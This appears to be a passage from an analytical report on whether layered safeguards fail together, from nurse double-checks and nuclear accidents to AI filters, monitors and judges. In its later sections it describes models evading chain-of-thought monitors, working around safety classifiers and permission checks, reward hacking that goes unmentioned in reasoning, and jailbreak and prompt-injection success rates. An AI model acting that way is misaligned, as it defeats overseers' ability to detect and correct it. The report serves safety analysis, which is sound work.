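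In two earlier experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek had people monitor an automated system alone or in pairs while doing other tasks. Members of a pair who expected only a team score each found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. If partners had missed failures independently, the pairs would still have beaten one person unless that person found at least about 89% of the failures. So either the people working alone were very good, or partners tended to miss the same failures. When members of a pair expected individual feedback, they worked as hard as people working alone, and the pairs did better than one person.

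Loafing is not inevitable, however. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search for rare letters in images that imitated mammograms. When second inspectors could not see the first inspector's marks, nobody loafed. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs found 71%, very close to the 73% expected from their members' individual scores if the two inspectors' errors were independent.

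In another version, the second inspectors saw marks they believed came from a reliable colleague. They spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors, but did not do significantly worse than people working alone. The pairs again found about two thirds of the targets in the final part of the test. Cymek suspects the larger effects in earlier experiments came from giving participants several tasks at once. That would be a concern for control rooms, where operators usually have several tasks at once.

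#### Double-checks by nurses

Hospitals commonly require two nurses to check a dose before giving it. An older comparison found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two nurses and 2.98 with one, according to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. The second nurse prevented fewer than a third of the errors, and the researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

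*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) helps explain why the benefit is so small. Observers at a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses, 3,563 of which required a double-check under hospital policy. Nurses double-checked these almost every time, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse shared information that could influence the second nurse's check, for example by stating the dose before the second nurse had worked it out.

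Each double-check took over six minutes, but where the policy required one, the researchers found no significant link with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Where checking was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds were 29% lower. The study was not randomized, so nurses who chose to check may have been more careful in other ways. A hospital manager who looked only at compliance would have thought the safeguard was working almost perfectly.

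None of the accident investigations measured whether people paid less attention because they had backups. But in two of the cases, regulators resembled the second nurse. To an outsider they were a second reviewer, but they depended largely on the first. US regulators relied on insurers' judgment of fire protection before the Browns Ferry fire, and European regulators relied on Airbus's rating of the icing incidents.

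### How institutions come to trust their safeguards

The IAEA's report on Fukushima puts much of the blame on a decades-old assumption that the technical design of Japan's nuclear plants was robust enough to withstand even very unlikely external events. Plant operators, regulators and the government reinforced this belief in one another, and staff tended not to question the level of safety. The IAEA concluded that owners were slow to make improvements as a result.

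The IAEA drew on interviews and documents, but it was looking back from a disaster, and almost any organization that has had one will turn out to have been too confident. Two other plants on the same coast had the same regulator, yet Onagawa's owner had built on high ground and Tokai Daini's had raised a wall after a new tsunami estimate. So owners could prepare for tsunamis despite the shared belief, but the belief probably made waiting easier to defend, because a manager who proposed an expensive seawall had to argue that an approved plant was unsafe.

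#### Sagan on adding guards

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could reduce security. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists Sagan's three reasons.

One problem is common-mode error, in which an added backup creates a new way for the whole system to fail. For example, a guard might help thieves. If one guard in 1,000 would do so (an invented figure), a force of 10 has about a 1% chance of including one, and a force of 50 has about a 5% chance. A traitor who knows the routines may defeat all the other guards at once.

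Sagan's other reasons concern behavior. In social shirking, each guard leaves the work to the others, as the members of Cymek's pairs did. In overcompensation, people who feel safer take more risks. For instance, a manager with a large guard force might store more dangerous material at the site, which would cancel out the safety gained from the extra guards.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is wrong to treat guards as redundant components that do not affect each other's performance, and added that the same problem arises wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. But Sagan's account is theoretical. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of a simple security system supported only two of the three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that the mechanisms can make a system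 worse, but not how often they do so at real sites. It also takes quite a large effect to make an extra guard harmful rather than just less useful than hoped, and the experiments on checking mostly found that extra checkers were less useful than hoped.

#### Landau and the high-reliability researchers

An older school of thought holds that overlap makes organizations dependable. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued against reformers who wanted to remove duplication from American government. He borrowed from engineering the idea that people can build a reliable system out of unreliable parts if the parts overlap. A single streamlined agency looks efficient, but nobody else is in a position to notice its mistakes. Landau saw federalism and the separation of powers as examples of such redundancy. He multiplied failure probabilities as engineers did for pumps, a calculation that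 is valid only if the overlapping parts fail independently.

Starting in the 1980s, "high-reliability" researchers at Berkeley studied organizations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers. They found that people's duties overlapped a great deal. During a carrier landing, several people watch the same approach from different positions, talk about it continuously, and have the authority to stop it. In *Complex Systems Failure*, Berniker (2012) contrasts this social psychology research with normal accident theory, which focuses on failures of complex technical systems and is more pessimistic.

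The high-reliability researchers chose organizations that already had good records, so they could not tell whether organizations with bad records had just as much overlap. But their findings are easier to reconcile with the experiments than the two schools' dispute suggests. People on a flight deck see different things, and colleagues notice if one of them stops paying attention. Cymek's pairs also did well when each person expected individual feedback, or when neither could see the other's marks. The nurses had neither advantage in most of their checks. Landau's case for overlap therefore holds up, but an organization chart does not show whether the overlapping people are checking independently.

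### Telling overconfidence from a reasonable bet

A safety decision can be sound and still end badly. If a plant owner protects against a flood that comes once in 10,000 years and it comes next week, the decision may have been a good one. Hindsight makes this hard to accept. As a presentation by the Aerospace Corporation (2026), which advises the US government on space systems, puts it, "We confuse outcomes with decisions." Readers of an accident report know which warnings mattered, but the people involved saw those warnings among many others.

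Counting accidents helps less than one might expect. By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and had suffered three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi. At Rasmussen's rate of one in 20,000, there should have been about 0.7. Three or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time, which counts against the estimate. But Rasmussen's team studied American light-water reactors, and Chernobyl was a very different design. Without it there were two accidents, and two or more would occur about 16% of the time. Even half a century of records worldwide leaves room for argument. (Counting the three melted cores at Fukushima separately would make the estimate look much worse, but it would treat one tsunami as three independent events.)

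How people used the evidence they had is more informative for telling a reasonable bet from inflated confidence. A reasonable bet rests on reasons that someone could have checked, and people revise it if the check goes badly, while inflated confidence tends to persist whatever happens. If people take both a quiet year and a near miss as proof that the safeguards work, they aren't using either one to test that belief. It also matters whether anyone looked for a shared cause of failure before claiming the benefit of a backup, and how much harm too much caution would have done.

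By these standards, the original tsunami estimate for Fukushima Daiichi was defensible, and the cable layout at Browns Ferry was too, with some allowance. The arrangement of generators 2B and 4B is harder to excuse, because an engineer could have used the existing drawings to trace their power through the basement, without having to predict a tsunami. The Browns Ferry managers who let workers keep using candles have even less excuse.

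In the pitot case, Airbus and the regulators had to rely on judgment about the ice clouds, but they could have checked whether crews were following the procedure by asking those who had already lost their airspeed readings.

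## Analyses of which AI safeguards depend on the same conditions

An engineer could have found the weakness in Fukushima Daiichi's backup power by tracing cables on a drawing. Researchers can look for similar weaknesses in AI safeguards by asking what each safeguard needs to work and whether the others need it too.

### The layers that developers describe

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that the company published with its model in September, describes these layers:

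- Safety training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals.
- Fast classifiers pick out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking, and a slower AI model called a safety reasoner decides whether to block the response.
- Activation classifiers look at patterns inside the model while it is producing an answer, and can pause the answer for a separate check.
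- A misalignment monitor reads an agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts), and can stop an agent that seems to be exceeding its instructions.
- Before release, OpenAI's staff and outside firms try to break through the safeguards.
- Account controls restrict or ban users who keep asking for dangerous help, and reserve the most sensitive abilities for vetted users.

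Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes similar measures, including model training, safeguards that act during an answer, account enforcement, trusted access and outside testing. It also has a section on AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model in case its training has failed to make it safe. According to *Building safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic combines automated detection with human review.

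Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers that protect people from its robots to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident gets through only where the holes line up. The comparison is common in safety work, but it doesn't show how often the holes line up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of the whole field: "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

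### What OpenAI's figures show about independence

Some of these layers depend on each other rather than back each other up. OpenAI's safety reasoner examines a conversation only if a fast classifier has flagged it, and the reasoner has to agree before it blocks the response. Suppose the classifiers flag 95% of dangerous conversations and the reasoner recognizes 95% of those. Together they stop about 90%, fewer than either would alone. This arrangement saves computing power and spares ordinary users from false alarms, but it doesn't count as two layers of protection. The fast classifiers do back each other up, because a flag from any one of them is enough to send a conversation to the reasoner.

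OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, "to decorrelate our safeguards". This should keep a mistake in one training run from affecting the other. But Knight and Leveson took much the same precaution with their 27 programmers, who worked separately and still misunderstood the same geometry. The model and the classifiers both enforce OpenAI's policy on which biology to withhold, so if the policy omits a danger, both will probably miss it.

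The published scores can't show how well the separation works, because OpenAI evaluates the model's refusals and its monitors separately. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested the model with its safeguards on. The protected system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The joint miss rate was therefore 17.1%. This rate may overstate the danger, because SecureBio and OpenAI may disagree about which requests the system should refuse, and not every answer that gets through is equally dangerous.

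A tester would also need each layer's miss rate on the same requests to find out whether the layers fail independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports such a comparison for safeguards on AI agents.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked which alignment techniques (ways of making AI systems act as people intend) would fail under the same conditions. They knew of no earlier study devoted to this question. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, and all fail in the same cases, using all ten together is less safe than using a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

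They chose seven techniques:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely.
- AI feedback: an AI model does the rating, following principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its teacher.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one that a human judge picks.
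- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that would explain and predict things but not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems, trains them on the combined result, and repeats the process with harder tasks.

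They compared these techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

- Safety tax: the technique costs so much money or performance that developers won't use it.
- Capability jumps: AI systems become extremely capable or improve very suddenly.
- Early deception: a model learns early in its training to pretend to be aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems that are supposed to check each other cooperate against their overseers.
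- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Dangerous generalization: a model behaves well in training but not in new situations.

In this version of their table, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable and a question mark means that they were unsure:

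| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
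| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five failure modes. This is because they all adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and they all need a supervisor who can tell good answers from bad ones. They are also the three most convenient techniques, since they are cheap and fit easily into how companies train models today. Because their failure modes overlap, a developer who combines them may gain little protection over using just one.

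Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate might expose a deceptive model that representation engineering could miss, and representation engineering should still work if models collude or if their answers are hard to judge. The only failure mode they share is dangerous generalization, which affects every technique in the table except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining the two, though they knew of no leading model trained with debate.

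They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently from the others over one that fails less often. Suppose technique A fails in 10% of cases. Technique B fails in 5%, all of them cases where A also fails, so A and B together fail in 5%. Technique C fails in 20% of cases, independently of A, so A and C together fail in 2%. C is therefore the better addition to A, even though it fails four times as often as B.

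### Problems with the table

The entries in the table are judgments, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". For example, the judgment that debate withstands deception relies on mathematical results showing that honest arguments can win under idealized conditions, but real judges get tired and can be persuaded by a bad argument.

The paper's table and text also conflict in a few places. In the table, iterated amplification is not vulnerable to early deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. Capability jumps are a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text, but the table has a question mark. These conflicts affect Dung and Mai's conclusion that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four, twice as many as representation engineering.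 The overlap among the three cheap techniques doesn't depend on any of the inconsistent entries.

A shared failure mode is also not the same as a measured correlation. Suppose that early deception occurs in 10% of models, and that two techniques fail only when it does. If both always fail in those models, they fail together 10% of the time. If each fails in half of them, independently of the other, they fail together 2.5% of the time. The table would show "yes" for both techniques in either case. (Even 2.5% is ten times what multiplication would give, since each technique fails 5% of the time overall.)

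Techniques with different failure modes can also fail together if the conditions that cause those failures tend to arise at the same time. A sudden jump in ability might make a model both too hard for a human judge to follow in a debate and better at deception. Debate and representation engineering could then both fail, although the table puts these weaknesses in separate columns.

The safety tax differs in kind from the other six problems, because a technique that nobody uses is a missing layer rather than a failed one. Most importantly, Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance. Most of their techniques would be part of model training, which OpenAI counts as a single layer. Their results are a good reason not to count several kinds of training as several layers, but they provide much less evidence about whether a filter would catch what the training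 misses.

### Coupling factors in AI safeguards

The coupling factors that engineers look for in pumps and generators have fairly close equivalents in AI. Layers built on the same base model resemble pumps of the same design. Anthropic uses Claude models, with special instructions or further training, as the classifiers that monitor Claude. OpenAI describes Astra's safety reasoner as similar to its gpt-oss-safeguard models. It made those models by further training its gpt-oss models, according to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* suggests using Gemini as a filter for concerns that earlier layers might miss.

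If a model fails to detect that a request is dangerous, a second copy used as a filter may fail too. But the filter only has to judge the conversation, not help the user, which may make the danger easier to detect. A developer could also use another company's model as the filter, although models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

A safer choice might be a layer that measures something else entirely, as the A330's angle-of-attack sensors did. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. Pairing them with classifiers that read the text gave the best accuracy with little compute. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) goes further and recommends giving layers partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component can't defeat them all.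 Probes make the observations more independent, but they still depend on the model whose activity they read.

Layers can also share training data and the assumptions behind it. OpenAI tests its biological safeguards against a framework it built from three detailed misuse scenarios, and it uses threat scenarios to create safety training examples. If no scenario covers a real danger, the model may not have learned to refuse it, and the tests may not reveal the gap. Airbus's icing specification had the same weakness, since it set the limits for all three probes on flight 447. OpenAI sensibly asked outside experts to review its scenarios.

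OpenAI also assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single dangerous answer getting past one layer. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make that help difficult to get. The assumption is plausible, but all three defenses depend on it. If one jailbreak worked at every step, succeeding many times would be little harder than succeeding once. OpenAI treats such "universal" jailbreaks as a particularly important threat.

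Account controls depend on the monitors, roughly as the generators at Daiichi depended on their switchgear. OpenAI reviews an account when its monitoring systems have found enough risky activity. If the monitors miss a user's dangerous requests, OpenAI is less likely to review that user's account.

All the layers at one company also share its managers, budget and launch date. If the company hurries a release, it may cut short safety training, filter tuning and testing all at once. Companies can move deadlines, however, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test its protections, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). But OpenAI's leaders also decided when the protections were good enough.

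Using AI systems for testing adds another shared dependency. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when similar models write, defend and test software, they can produce defects that are hard to detect at any stage. OpenAI uses AI attackers to create jailbreaks for both training and testing. To check whether Astra had learned to resist more than the attacks it trained on, OpenAI took half the prompts in its main jailbreak tests from an attacker it had not used in training. This is better than testing with familiar attacks, but OpenAI still chose both attackers.

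### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator doesn't share the developer's launch date or its reasons to think well of its own work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had four private firms search for jailbreaks. The firms could see which safeguard stage had blocked an attempt, so they could probe likely weak points more systematically than an ordinary user. They found no jailbreak that met the criteria for a serious one, but OpenAI set those criteria and controlled the firms' access.

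Some evidence suggests that outsiders find problems insiders have missed. METR, which assesses risks from AI, reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also show why access matters. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates research. The evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this material can find mistakes in the company's argument, but may not notice a problem that the company has overlooked. European regulators were in a similar position when they relied on Airbus's rating of the icing incidents.

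An evaluator who can attack the systems directly, as the METR employee did, depends less on the company's account of them but still needs the company's permission. When several companies rely on the same evaluator, that creates a new coupling factor. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A blind spot in METR's methods could affect the assessments of all four companies. Using several evaluators, as OpenAI did in its search for jailbreaks, should help if they don't all run the same kinds of tests.

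### How AI safeguards differ from reactors

An attacker responds to defenses and looks for whatever still gets through, whereas the tsunami would have been just as high if TEPCO had moved its switchboards upstairs. Eckhardt and Lee's formula for joint failure averages over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs, and an attacker can change those weights. Suppose only one kind of request gets past every layer, and it makes up one in 10,000 dangerous requests. The joint miss rate is 0.01% in ordinary use, but 100% for someone who has learned to write that kind of request.

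A low average miss rate is therefore not enough, and developers also try to make weaknesses hard to find. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and wants finding one to take considerable time and effort. Google DeepMind (2025) also says that no model is completely immune, and aims to make attacks require more effort and resources. Tests that allow repeated attempts come closer to measuring how hard weaknesses are to find. The testing company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. With 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated a success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Searching for a weakness also leaves a record of failed attempts, which may get the attacker banned.

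The model itself could also look for gaps in the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment as the "primary lever" against misbehavior and monitoring as an additional layer. These two layers may be strongly dependent because, unlike a broken pump, a model that training has failed to align may have a reason to evade the monitor.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI notes that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. There are also a few cases from real use. Anthropic caught its Mythos 5.1 model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored,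 a figure that excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

AI developers have a major advantage over nuclear engineers because they can test their safeguards together far more often. A developer can send millions of dangerous requests through every layer, whereas nobody can flood a reactor thousands of times to see which backups survive. If none of 4.6 million requests got past every layer, the developer could be 99% confident that fewer than one in a million such requests would get through. One part of OpenAI's automated attacks on Astra used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. The attackers could see the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which outsiders can't. They found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added defenses against them.

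But the confidence would apply only to the tested model and to requests like those in the test. AI companies replace their models every few months, whereas airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades. OpenAI has to retrain its activation classifiers for each model because the models' internal patterns differ, so a joint miss rate for one model may not hold for the next.

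## Measurements of shared errors in AI models and safeguards

In an invented example, a company has two AI filters that each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and a tester sends the same 1,000 dangerous requests to both. If the filters failed independently, about 10 would get past both (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1). The tester finds 60:

| | Second filter catches it | Second filter misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
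| **First filter catches it** | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| **First filter misses it** | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The second filter misses 60 of the 100 requests that get past the first, a conditional miss rate of 60%. If the two filters' errors were independent, that rate would be 10%, and adding the second filter would cut the misses from 100 to 10 instead of to 60. A single filter that misses 6% of requests would give the same protection and might block fewer harmless requests, since every extra filter adds false alarms.

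The result doesn't show how much a third filter would help, because two different patterns of failure could give 100 misses for each filter and 60 for the pair. In the first, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, about 167 of the requests are hard, and each filter misses a random 60% of those and catches everything else. A third filter of the same kind would cut the joint misses to 36. In the second, no filter of this kind recognizes 58 of the requests, and the filters miss a few of the others independently. A third filter would then leave 58 joint misses. To find out how much the third filter helps, the company would have to test all three together.

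The 60% is also imprecise because it rests on only 100 misses. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Testing better filters takes more requests. If each filter missed only 1% of requests, the tester would need 10,000 requests to collect 100 misses by the first filter.

Some joint failures will not appear in such a test. The tester may leave out a whole kind of dangerous request or wrongly grade a dangerous answer as harmless. Testers also normally test the filters when both are working, so they will not discover that one overloaded server or one wrong setting can switch off both.

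### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Public leaderboards record how each model answered each question, so much of the data needed to measure shared errors on ordinary questions already exists. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two of these leaderboards, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other Stanford University's Helm. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

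| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer in the average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

(The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four.)

Models with the same maker or design agreed only a little more than other pairs. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared base architecture added about 8 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and coming from the same company added about 7. The average pair's agreement was 30 points above chance, so most of that excess would remain if a developer bought its second model from a competitor.

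More accurate models also agreed more in their mistakes, especially when both models in a pair were accurate, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. Some of the agreement is hard to explain. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

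These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err, not how often the second errs when the first does, so they are not conditional miss rates. The distinction matters less for voting, because a majority of three models is wrong only if at least two give the same wrong answer. But a filter has only two possible outputs, so two filters that both miss a request always make the same mistake.

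Kim and colleagues' experiment with résumés comes closer to measuring a joint miss rate. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interviewed the quarter of applicants that their model ranked highest. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, though, so part of this overlap comes from models correctly rejecting the same people.

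### A measure corrected for accuracy

Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. At 90% accuracy, two independent models would both be right on 81% of questions, and at 50% accuracy on only 25%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore devised a measure called CAPA, which subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

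CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take two models that each get 70% of ten-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% of the questions and would pick the same wrong answer on another 1% (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 9), so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 65%, CAPA is 0.15 / 0.5, or 0.3. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a negative score means that they agree less. (The full version uses the probability that a model gives to each option, and not just its first choice.)

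The same formula works for filters. The two filters in the invented example agree on 92% of requests, counting those both catch and those both miss. Independent filters with the same miss rates would agree on 82%. CAPA is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, using two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

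The cause of this trend was not established. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain it. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Mamba models, which have a quite different internal design, may not add much diversity.

Both studies used the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so they support each other less than two independent studies would. But Kim and colleagues found the same trend on Helm and in the résumé ratings. Errors in the answer keys could explain some of this trend. If the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing a mistake, and such questions make up more of the apparent mistakes as models improve.

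Even if the trend is real, pairs of better models can be safer. Suppose that two older filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and that the second misses 30% of those that get past the first. Together they miss 3%. Two newer filters might each miss 2%, with the second missing 60% of those that get past the first, so that together they miss 1.2%. But the second filter in the newer pair catches only 40% of what the first misses, compared with 70% in the older pair.

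Both studies used models released by early 2025 or before, and the leaderboard questions test knowledge and reasoning, not the ability to recognize danger. In a newer experiment with coding agents, Ron and colleagues (2026) found the same few mistakes recurring across models from several companies. Filters based on such models very likely share some errors, but these studies don't establish how much the errors of any particular pair overlap.

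### AI judges that accept their own mistakes

Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers, which is cheaper than paying people. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each provider to grade the other models on the Helm questions, treating the judge's own answers as correct. Each judge scored less accurate models too high, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. It scored more accurate models too low. Scores tended to be most inflated for models from the judge's own company.

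Goel and colleagues tested whether a judge from another company would solve the problem. Nine judges marked 39 models' free-form answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model from Meta 67% correct. But on the multiple-choice versions, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model got 41%.

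The bias extended beyond models from the same family. Across all the judges, the average correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since accurate models deserve high scores and also resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues removed the effect of accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They did not show that similarity causes the high scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without also making it worse.

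This kind of bias could distort the filter test. If the tester uses an AI model to decide which answers were dangerous, and that model overlooks half of the 60 requests that both filters missed, the company will report only 30 joint misses. The filters will then look safer than they are, and testing more requests with the same grader will not correct the error.

Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, with the weaker model in each pair labeling the training data for the stronger. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes.

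They also mention a case that directly involves safeguards. Researchers had proposed "unlearning", which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge, as a complement to training it to refuse dangerous requests. Later work found that the two methods had similar effects on the model's behavior. This fits Dung and Mai's warning about counting several kinds of training as separate layers.

### Traits passed through training data

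A filter may also pick up a flaw from the model whose output developers use to train it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this, called subliminal learning, between models that share a base model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it write something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers. The data contains no references to cats, but the student sometimes acquires the obsession and may name cats when asked about its favorite animal.

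Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and showed it in a small Qwen model. Another group found it in a small Google model.

A harmful tendency might spread in the same way as a fondness for cats, which is a concern for anyone who builds a filter and the model it guards from the same base model. If the main model has acquired a bad tendency and the developer trains the filter on examples that the main model wrote, the filter might acquire the tendency too, and a person who read the examples would see nothing wrong with them. This is an inference from the experiments, which did not involve filters.

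Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small set of added numbers instead of all the model's existing ones. If so, developers could avoid the problem by training the filter another way. But nobody outside OpenAI can easily check this for the GPT models, because the company doesn't disclose how its service for customizing them works.

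### How one penalty affected both behavior and monitoring

Training can also weaken a monitor without changing it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that recognizes a test and prints the expected answer.

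A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by taking them without writing about them. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and the second way is often easier because the model keeps the benefit of the shortcut.

Google analyzed the effect in its safety report, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The first two rows of this table set the level at the start of training to 100:

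| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Words about hacking in its written reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Reward hacking had probably risen by about a quarter, although someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty had cut it by 61%. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of them, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. That fall is much smaller than 61%, so the model also seems to have used fewer telltale words about the hacks it did mention.

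This is a common-cause failure of two safeguard layers. Training was supposed to improve the model's behavior, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning was supposed to catch what training missed. One grading mistake made the behavior worse and also removed evidence the monitor needed. A monitor that caught every hack mentioned in the reasoning would have gone from missing 11% of all hacks to missing 36%.

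Google detected the problem because it also examined the solutions, where the penalty had not removed the signs of it in the same way. A monitor that checks what a model does has a different weakness from one that reads its reasoning, which is a fairly strong argument for using both.

There is reasonably good evidence that the penalty was responsible. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. But Google analyzed only a small run that was not part of any model it released.

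A similar accident at OpenAI seems to have done less harm. OpenAI had mistakenly graded some models' reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), during reinforcement learning (RL), the kind of training that uses scores. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had. The two cases are compatible, since the effect presumably depends on how strong the penalty is and how long it lasts.

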